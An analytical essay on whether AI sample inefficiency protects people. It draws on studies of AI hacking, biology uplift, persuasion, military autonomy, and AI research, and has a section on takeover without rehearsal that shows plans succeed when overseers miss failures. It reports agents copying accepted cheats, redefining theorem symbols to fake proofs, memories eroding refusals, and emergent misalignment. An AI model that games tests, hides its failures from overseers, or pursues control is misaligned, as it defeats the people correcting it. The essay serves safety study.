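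The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic's programme included up to $100 million in credits, so the organisations may simply have searched much harder. In curl, a heavily checked code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Skill at writing exploits matters more for the safety buffer because an agent can test an exploit on a private copy of the software. If the exploit works, the agent knows at once that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms than earlier models.

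A whole company network is harder to copy than a program, so an attacker may have to learn its layout during the attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a test of this. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's earlier simulation, an attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy, the successor to that simulation, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

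The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy network, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, released only months earlier, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

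The models had not been trained on this network. They learned during the attack, much as Astra did in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Twelve successes in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 22%. A failure rate near that limit would suit an attacker very well, though a bank would never accept it in its own software.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test was easier than a real attack because no security team was watching and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version.

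The missing security team matters most here, because an agent that experiments for 15 hours inside a live network will make mistakes, and each one gives defenders a chance to catch it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to the agency, the attackers' tools search more quickly and thoroughly than people, learn from failures instantly and cost little to run. But they exploit only familiar weaknesses, and so far they are noisy and easy to detect. The agency warns that later tools may be quieter.

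Three weeks earlier, Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, said the danger came from flaws that people had tolerated for too long and that attackers could now find and exploit on a huge scale (quoted in Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). Attacks like these need almost no practice, because somebody else worked out the method years ago. The remaining protection comes from defenders who fix known flaws and watch their networks. The learner's sample inefficiency does almost nothing to protect an organisation that does neither.

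### Biology needs hands as well as knowledge

Textbooks and papers explain much of biology, but laboratory work also requires skills that people usually learn by doing, such as keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy. An AI that knows the theory may be unable to teach these skills.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public test of this. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience five tasks that together model the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, with their biology safeguards turned off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and as many attempts as they liked, but no instructions or human help.

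| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But the AI group got further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. It also successfully grew cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so advice can save some real trials. However, the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA fragments and materials to use, and both groups rated YouTube, where a video can show how to hold a pipette, as more helpful than any single model.

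The result is weaker evidence of safety than the headline comparison suggests. So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models are also more than a year old, and participants had only four hours of training in using them. The researchers say the findings may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

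The trial left out some obstacles too. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy anything, whereas someone working in secret would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention. Participants also practised the steps as separate tasks and never had to combine them into one project.

AI helps novices much more on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. We would expect this contrast with Hong's trial if pretraining supplies knowledge but not dexterity, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from dexterity alone because the two studies used different tasks.

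Design is also moving to computers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models had designed small proteins that bind to chosen targets, which is often an early step in making a drug. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a laboratory tested 322 designs and found that 35 (10.9%) bound, with at least one success for each of the five targets.

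If the results are independent, a laboratory would have to test about 26 such designs for a 95% chance that at least one binds. It can test them all in the same round, so the low success rate adds cost but hardly any time.

This doesn't show that general models have reduced the number of attempts. RFdiffusion, an older program built specifically for protein design, had a reported success rate of 19%, though on different targets. At that rate, only 15 designs would be needed. Specialised programs also supplied the amino acid sequences for OpenAI's designs and selected which designs to test. The models did far better when they started from existing molecules. When they redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, 128 of the 182 new sequences (70%) bound.

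The advance is mainly that a general model can now do work that used to require a specialised one, so the user needs less expertise. A protein that binds in a test tube may still have no useful or harmful effect in a living body. Finding out takes days, weeks or months of experiments on cells and animals. Of the four activities that do direct harm, biology still seems to have the largest safety buffer.

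### Persuasion has plenty of test subjects

By contrast, examples and feedback for persuasion are relatively easy to get. Existing text is full of arguments, sales pitches and lies, and an agent can start a conversation with almost anyone and get a reply within minutes.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) measured how much practice helps. The study tested 19 language models on about 77,000 people in Britain. The researchers trained a second model on tens of thousands of earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted several replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. Training models to persuade increased their effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. The most persuasive set-up moved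 opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate.

Many copies of an agent working at once could get through tens of thousands of practice conversations quickly. At ten minutes each, 50,000 conversations would take one copy almost a year, but a thousand copies little more than eight hours. The researchers paid their participants, but a company with a popular chatbot already has far more than 50,000 conversations every day.

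Real elections seem to be harder. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris before the 2024 US election moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, the effect on opposition voters was about 10 points. All participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. Outside an experiment, most people would close the chat, so these figures probably overstate the effect the chatbots would have in a real campaign.

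Fraud requires persuading someone to act, rather than to change an opinion. In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues with 101 people, deceptive emails that an AI had researched and written by itself got 54% of recipients to click a link. Emails written by human experts did equally well, and ordinary junk mail got 12%. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), by Gressel and colleagues, reports a test of slower deception, in which 22 people exchanged messages for a week with a language model and a human, believing both to be people. At the end, 46% complied with a harmless request from the model, compared with 18% for the human. With so few participants, the size of that difference is very uncertain, but the model did at least as well as the human without any experience of committing fraud.

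Failed attempts at fraud rarely alert anyone. Most people who recognize a fraudulent message delete it, and the sender moves on to the next address. Email providers and banks do notice patterns across many attempts and change their filters in response, so a fraudster has to keep learning. Learning to manipulate a particular institution over several months would be slower still. But hardly any buffer remains against ordinary fraud aimed at large numbers of people.

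### Military aircraft learn mostly in simulators

Flying is easier to simulate than biology, as the racing drones showed, and armed forces began using simulation to train programs for air combat several years ago. In August 2020 the US defence research agency DARPA staged five simulated dogfights between an experienced F-16 pilot and a program from Heron Systems. The program won all five. The company said it had practised in 4 billion simulations. The program also had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no real aircraft has.

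DARPA and the US Air Force then moved to a modified F-16, the X-62A, with safety pilots on board. Between December 2022 and September 2023 they made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. By the end, the AI was manoeuvring at close range against an F-16 with a human pilot. Like the racing drones, it practised mainly in simulation, and the real flights revealed what the simulator had left out. There were few flights by the standards of machine learning, but each needed an aircraft, a crew and engineers to work out what had gone wrong.

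A European project involved even less flying. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab and the German company Helsing let an AI agent called Centaur fly a Gripen E fighter on three flights, facing another real Gripen on the third. The combat was at long range, so it depended more on position and sensor data than on violent manoeuvres and was probably easier to simulate. The companies published too little to show how well the agent fought.

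Many small drones in Ukraine now carry software that steers them over the last stretch after a person has chosen the target, so they can keep going if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her estimate comes from wartime experience, not a controlled comparison. Ukraine had collected about 2 million hours of drone video by the end of 2024. Developers can train software on these recordings without flying drones, as Dreamer 4 trained on recordings of Minecraft, but the recordings exist only because thousands of crews flew real missions.

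A military drone crash is news in a peaceful country but attracts little notice on a front line, where many drones crash every day. War therefore removes much of the protection that comes from people noticing failed trials. But it also makes learning harder, because the enemy changes its jamming and tactics, so a simulator based on last month's fighting may already be inaccurate.

Lack of hardware probably limits an autonomous agent more than lack of practice. A state can supply aircraft, weapons and a place to test them, but an agent acting alone would first have to buy or steal them. Robots that fight on the ground must also cope with physical contact and clutter, which simulators still represent poorly.

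### AI research runs on computation

An AI researcher's experiment is a program that trains or tests a model, so real trials can run entirely in a data centre. These trials take computation, and an agent that chooses better experiments needs less of it.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured this with eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Each attempt could use 40 hours on one H100, a chip made for AI. For comparison, 24 experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and the researchers took the best expert attempt at each. They then calculated:

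**compute multiplier = computation the expert needed / computation the model needed, for the same score**

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically matched the best expert's 40-hour result after about 17 hours. The 95% confidence interval is 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied widely between tasks. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

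The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. The final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. The speed at which models reach an expert's result is therefore improving faster than before, while the margin by which they exceed it is growing at about the same rate.

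The tasks suit a fast learner because scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the model had to devise its own measure of progress, the multiplier for the older Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had never faced the harder version, but the change is in the direction we would expect.

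Models also handled noise worse than the best people did. The strongest experts first repeated the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it risked pursuing differences that were due to chance, although more computing power could make up for some of the wasted effort.

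An agent that can accurately predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, just as a robot can replace real trials with imagined practice. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from each one's description and the results of earlier experiments. The models closed about half the gap in accuracy between simply guessing the previous score and the best forecast that noise allows.

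Thousands of small experiments like these can run in parallel, and a failed one alarms nobody because most research ideas don't work. But some questions about the largest models can only be answered by training one, which takes weeks or months, and *TasteVal* can't show how well an agent would choose experiments of that size. Developers will also see what their agents are running, as long as somebody reads the records. This gives people a chance to supervise the work, but that chance comes from how developers manage their agents and has little to do with how many trials the learner needs.

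### Can an agent seize control without a rehearsal?

No AI has ever taken over a country or the world, and an agent couldn't practise a full takeover because the first serious attempt would put people on guard. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that people may get only one chance to align a superhuman AI. An AI that wanted power might face the same problem, since it might not get another chance if it failed.

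Some people find an agent's lack of practice reassuring because it makes failure likely, and the agent may know this and not try. An untried plan usually has unforeseen faults, and it can fail even when each part works. In Hong's trial, more than two-thirds of the people with AI could grow cells, but only one in twenty completed all three core tasks. Governments, companies and the public would also react in ways that the agent could not fully predict from past data.

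The opposing view is that an agent can practise the skills separately and combine them later in a dangerous activity. Finding weaknesses in networks, earning money, persuading people and managing large projects are all useful in ordinary jobs. An agent that did such work for years would gain most of the relevant experience with its employer's approval, and nobody would recognise it as rehearsal.

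There is some evidence that models can combine familiar skills in new ways. In Zero Energy, they found routes through the network that its designers hadn't planned. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' official research submissions and found none with a truly new component. Most of the more successful runs combined known methods. So did 72% of the human experts' submissions, none of which had a new component either. Expert-level work often consists of combining known parts well.

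Human history also counts against the reassuring view, because it shows that a first attempt at seizing power can work. The political scientists Powell and Thyne counted 457 attempted coups between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Few of the plotters can have had much practice at overthrowing governments. But they were often officers who already commanded soldiers, they tended to act in unstable states, and they could learn from earlier coups elsewhere. An AI could read about the same coups, but it wouldn't start with an army, and taking over one weak state is far easier than holding power over everyone. So we can't use the success rate of about half to estimate an AI's chances.

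How much rehearsal a plan needs depends heavily on whether people notice its failures. Suppose a plan has k steps, and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. When an attempt fails, people notice with probability q and stop the plan. Otherwise the agent tries the step again. The chance that the whole plan succeeds is:

**P = [p / (p + (1 − p)q)]ᵏ**

For ten steps with an 80% chance of success each time, the results are:

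| Share of failures that people notice | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| All | 11% |
| Half | 31% |
| One in ten | 78% |
| One in a hundred | 98% |

The agent is equally unpractised in every row. When failures go unnoticed, it can practise during the attempt itself, as Astra did in Zero Energy. The formula assumes that the agent can repeat each step and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. These assumptions are more realistic for breaking into a computer than for winning over a general.

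The case for expecting failure is therefore strongest when a plan depends on how particular people respond to something they have never seen, and when one mistake would expose the whole plan. It is much weaker when the plan consists mostly of quiet work on computers. Giving software control of more infrastructure, money and weapons would make such computer-based plans more feasible, even if learning algorithms never improved.

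For the five activities themselves, the four questions have these answers in late 2026:

| Activity | Is the skill in existing data? | Can an agent practise in simulation? | How long does feedback take? | Do people notice failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Mostly | Yes, on copied software; less well for private networks | Seconds to hours | Never on a private copy; often on a live network, if somebody is watching |
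| Biology | The theory is; much of the hands-on skill isn't | Some design work; very little laboratory work | Days to months | Seldom inside a private laboratory, though purchases may attract attention |
| Persuasion and fraud | Yes | Partly, but real conversations are easy to get | Minutes to days; months for lasting influence | Rarely one at a time; more often as a pattern |
| Physical force | Partly, and armed forces hold much of the data | Flight, mostly; an enemy's response, poorly | Minutes per mission, but longer to prepare the next test | Usually in peacetime; much less in war |
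| AI research | Mostly, apart from unpublished know-how | Little need, since small experiments are real trials | Minutes to days; weeks or months for the largest models | Developers can see them, but failed experiments are routine |

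## Is a slow learner safer than a fast one?

Failed attempts give useful warning only if people notice them before the agent has learned the skill. Suppose an agent needs 10,000 trials to learn to break into a certain kind of network, nearly all of them fail, and defenders notice one failure in a thousand. On average, they notice the first after about 1,000 trials, with 9,000 still to go. That leaves them about a year to respond if each trial takes an hour, but only two and a half hours if each takes a second. An agent that needs only 50 trials has about a 5% chance of being noticed before it learns the skill.

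Slow learning also gives developers time to notice that they are rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose a company rewards a customer service agent for high ratings, and the agent gradually learns that giving refunds raises its ratings. If refunds rise from 2% of calls to 4% over a month, the company can change the reward before refunds reach 40%.

The drawback of slow learning is that an agent that needs 10,000 trials to learn a task fails in nearly all of them. If each failure hurts somebody, the agent may do most of its harm while it is still learning.

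### Learning what is dangerous by doing it

A program that learns purely by trial and error avoids a harmful action only after trying it, or a similar one, and receiving a penalty. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a person could prevent the harm by stepping in first. In each of three Atari games, one outcome was defined as a catastrophe: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

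1. For the first 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the program chose a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the program received a penalty.
2. The researchers trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker took over, and the program went on training at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Without oversight, the programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped every attempt by a program that the researchers had trained to seek out the catastrophe. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000 but did not eliminate them.

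The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them, and those programs never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the cause was probably catastrophic forgetting. A program that had mastered the game rarely encountered the danger, so its training gradually overwrote what it had learned about avoiding it. The probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept swinging between almost zero and 30%.

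Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment let the program repeat the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker had learned from few scenes like that and didn't block it, and deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training data and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. A slow learner's failures can therefore appear long after the human overseer has left, as this one did.

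*Trial without Error* also estimates how much human work such oversight takes:

**C = t × ρ × N**

The time a person spends watching (C) is the product of the time needed to judge one observation (t), the number of observations for each catastrophic one (ρ), and the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs (N). In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about four and a half hours. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated at least a year, because a program might need 100 million frames just to reach all the rooms.

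A better learner would reach those rooms sooner, but the overseer could also have to watch it for longer. Once the Pong program had learned to avoid the catastrophe, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. At that rate, collecting 120 examples would take 110 days of continuous watching. A program that still makes frequent mistakes is therefore a more useful source of examples, provided its catastrophic actions are blocked.

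### Exploring within a safety budget

Saunders and colleagues suggested that a program with a world model might learn to avoid dangers it had never met, as chemists avoid substances that have never poisoned anyone. Researchers now do this with some success. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start with a cautious policy from a simulator or old data and let the learner depart from it only while the following holds:

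**cost so far + γᵗ × Q(s, a) < d**

Here d is the safety budget for one attempt. Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the learner takes action a in situation s and then hands control back to the cautious policy. The factor γᵗ makes later costs count for less. If we ignore that factor, a learner with a budget of 10 that has used 4 may take an action with an estimated cost of 5 but not one of 7. The estimate rises where the world model is uncertain, so the learner is most restricted there and can take more actions as the model improves.

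The researchers tested the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to get past three tyres to a goal. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its safety budget throughout training and ended up scoring about twice as well as the cautious policy on their reward measure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success on real robots with a method that requires each plan to be safe in several plausible models of the world at once. Safe exploration of this kind depends on good priors and good predictions, which also make a learner sample-efficient, so in these experiments learning safely and learning efficiently went together.

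But the guarantees hold only if somebody supplies a starting policy that is already safe, the model estimates its own uncertainty correctly, and the designers have listed the right dangers as costs. A nonzero budget also allows some harm. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that the budget for accidents should be zero, but notes that current methods can be far from that. On the hardest simulated navigation tasks, learning made progress only with a budget of around 17 units of cost.

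Long training weakens such guarantees too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that a learner stays safe with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of updates and δ the risk accepted in each. If δ is one in a million, the guaranteed probability falls from 99% after 10,000 updates to 90% after 100,000.

### People's judgement is scarce as well

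That method gets its goal from people's feedback, which is scarce. Suppose a person takes ten minutes to judge whether an agent handled a complicated request as the user would have wanted. A learner that needs 10,000 such judgements would take up about 1,667 hours of people's time, or 42 working weeks, while one that needs 100 would take up about 17 hours.

Computers can grade millions of attempts at algebra or programming at little cost. An inefficient learner can therefore become highly skilled at anything a program can check while still knowing little about what people want. This is probably the best argument against finding slow learning reassuring, because the learner gets the least practice on the lessons that matter most for safety.

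Developers can train a model to replace the human judge, as Saunders and colleagues did, but the learner may then find cases the model misjudges. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates more of the human's role, using real robots. A second learning agent decides when to interrupt the first and what to do instead, and a person remains only as a backstop.

### Tests that go out of date

Fast learning creates a different problem for oversight. A pre-release test measures only the version tested, and an agent that keeps learning after release may soon behave differently.

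In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent work through ordinary software tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the saved strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, although its weights hadn't changed. Telling it to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9%.

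The change can also be sudden. In a simulated customer service job, an agent's behaviour was stable for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and by round 60 was far less safe. This is the same refund problem described at the start of the section, but without the month of warning. Each check used only ten test requests, so the size of the change is uncertain.

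*TAME* (2026) found more generally that agents can get better at their tasks while becoming less trustworthy, so a developer who monitors only task performance would miss the decline in trustworthiness. The paper also describes a way of filtering memories that reduces this decline.

### One accepted cheat

Agents can also learn bad habits from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

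Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted. The instructions explain part of this difference, because teams were also told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats that agents could see. Seeing one instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

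Catching cheats gave limited protection. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. They may have copied the method despite its label because nothing else passed the test.

These results have important limits. About 80% of the agents used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The habit also weakened when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. After the handover, the figures were 39% and 32%.

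A cheat can last longer when agents share a library. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that one agent in a group working on mathematics found it could redefine a theorem's symbols to make the statement trivially true. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof, other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques, and the group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that in a similar case, agents that found the shared messages may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

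### Narrow lessons with broad effects

When a bad lesson goes into the weights, it can spread to unrelated behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank.

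Six thousand examples is very little data compared with the trillions of tokens in pretraining. It is probably enough because the model has already learned to imitate malicious characters, and the further training only has to make it do so more often. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation. When the researchers removed a particular pattern of internal activity throughout training, broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference. In terms of the earlier bits example, the bad behaviour starts with a high prior probability, so selecting it takes little evidence.

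Training data need not look harmful to make a model misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) trained models on false but harmless answers about subjects such as cooking and sport, and found that the more strongly a model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. The same relationship held when the researchers updated a single fact, as a developer might to keep a deployed model current. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), even training on behaviour that was right in one context raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality in a different context from at most 3.4% to at least 29.2%.

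Most of this evidence comes from artificial datasets. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment after training a model to cheat on real coding tasks, although the model became more deceptive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that a single misalignment rate can include both new behaviour and problems the model had before training.

### Can good examples undo the damage as quickly?

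A fast learner should also respond quickly to correction. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on 6,000 insecure programs and trained it on secure ones. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. Those 140 examples were about a fortieth of the number used in the insecure training. Training on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well.

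However, that comparison favors the secure programs. GPT-4o had been trained extensively to behave well before anyone misaligned it, so the secure programs were restoring its earlier behavior. The researchers also didn't look for the smallest number of bad examples that would misalign it.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested the speed of correction more carefully by training a model on bad, then good, then bad financial advice. At first, 40 good examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of bad ones. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They studied one model and mainly one kind of advice, so this doesn't overturn the result with secure code, but it makes any claim of easy correction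 less certain.

How people correct the model also matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a model on 6,849 pieces of bad medical advice mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Some versions of the training data left out part of the bad advice, and others replaced that part with correct answers to the same questions.

| Share of bad advice changed | Misaligned answers after deletion | Misaligned answers after correction |
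|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

The difference at 10% could be due to chance, but the larger differences probably aren't. Deleting half of the bad lessons hardly helped, which suggests that removing an agent's worst memories may not be enough to repair it. Correcting half of them worked much better, but one answer in seven was still misaligned.

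Timing also matters. In Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20% of them cheated if the system hadn't labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted it.

Nobody seems to have measured whether good and bad lessons are equally easy to learn from a neutral starting point, with equally long examples. The existing results suggest that it depends on what the model already expects and which lesson arrives first. Even a perfectly correctable agent does harm until somebody notices the problem:

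**harmful actions = actions per hour × (hours until somebody notices + hours to correct)**

If an agent mishandles 100 requests an hour and nobody notices for a week, it will mishandle 16,800 before correction begins. Cutting the time to correct it from a day to an hour would prevent only 2,300 errors.

### When slowness protects people

Slow learning makes people safer when failures are small and people notice and act on them. A robot arm that drops a part two hundred times does little damage, and its owner can see what it can't yet do. An agent learning to run a chemical plant could cause a disaster with a single failure, and needing more trials would give it more chances to do so. If an agent practises on a private copy of a program, even many failures there won't alert anyone.

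Visible failures still don't help if nobody can respond. Vaid notes that some of the agents in DeepMind's group reported the cheating but couldn't stop it. A regulator, by contrast, could take Waymo's cars off the freeway.

Developers can get much of the same benefit from a fast learner by deliberately delaying its updates. They can hold back new memories and weight changes, test the updated agent, and keep the old version in case they need to restore it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that these tests must measure safety directly, because evidence that an update made an agent more capable doesn't show whether it is still safe. A one-day delay gives people a day to review the update without requiring the agent to make thousands of extra mistakes.

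## How long might the protection last?

The delay that comes from slow learning shrinks whenever somebody finds a better way for agents to learn, whereas people can keep a deliberate delay in place for as long as they choose. How long the protection from slow learning lasts therefore depends partly on how often learning methods improve.

### How fast sample efficiency has improved

Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, fixed a score on a task and read from each published training curve how many samples, S, a program needed to reach it. That gives a simple measure:

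**sample efficiency = 1 / S**

Dorner then fitted an exponential curve to the best results known at each publication date. The curve gives a doubling time for sample efficiency, which is how long it took for the number of samples needed to halve.

| Task and target | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Atari, matching DQN | 11 months |
| Atari, matching three of DQN's successors | 10, 15 and 18 months |
| Simulated movement, with exact positions supplied | 5 to 24 months, 11 on average |
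| Simulated movement, learned from images | 4 to 9 months, 5 on average |

The Atari figures use the median score over 57 games. The image-based tasks had existed only since 2018, so their short doubling times are the least reliable.

Progress came in bursts. It almost stopped on Atari in 2016, then picked up in 2017 when researchers began predicting the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. Some large gains needed no new idea. Researchers made one program, Rainbow, more than ten times as sample-efficient when data was scarce, mainly by having it train more often on each sample. At one doubling a year, a gain that large would take over three years. Nobody had tuned Rainbow to save samples before, because simulated play was so easy to generate.

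For the same reason, the most ambitious projects used more samples even as programs came to need fewer. Dorner found that they used 200 million frames per game in 2015 and 90 billion about five years later. They also processed frames much faster. DQN took 9.5 days to process its 200 million frames, while MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours in 2019.

Later Atari results suggest a similar pace followed by a slowdown. EfficientZero needed 500 times less data than DQN, which amounts to nine doublings of sample efficiency in about six and a half years, or one every nine months, though it was tested on fewer games. The best average score after two hours of play more than quadrupled between 2019 and 2021 but rose by only a quarter over the next three years. Gains in score don't translate directly into gains in sample efficiency, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks.

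For language models, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured savings in computation rather than data. Patel and Han trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better datasets cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut computation by a factor of about 44, which means efficiency doubled every 13 months. With better model designs and training methods alone, it doubled only every 38 months.

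The smaller figure is probably the better guide. Cleaner datasets help only where someone can produce them, and nobody has done so for many of the skills that still require real trials. But the smaller figure may be too low, because the experiments used very little computation by current standards, and Patel and Han think the main value of newer designs was to make far larger training runs possible. Developers have also had little reason to save data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports a fivefold gain in data efficiency from a single recipe designed to do so.

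### What a doubling time implies

If a machine needs G times as many trials as it would have to need for the safety buffer to disappear, the wait is:

**years = log₂(G) × doubling time in months / 12**

| Doubling time | Hundredfold gap | Thousandfold gap | Hundred-thousandfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 4.2 years |
| 12 months | 6.6 years | 10 years | 17 years |
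| 18 months | 10 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 38 months | 21 years | 32 years | 53 years |

The top row matches how fast AI systems have recently improved at choosing experiments, according to Jaffe and Sherburn. The other rows roughly match Atari and the language-model recipes.

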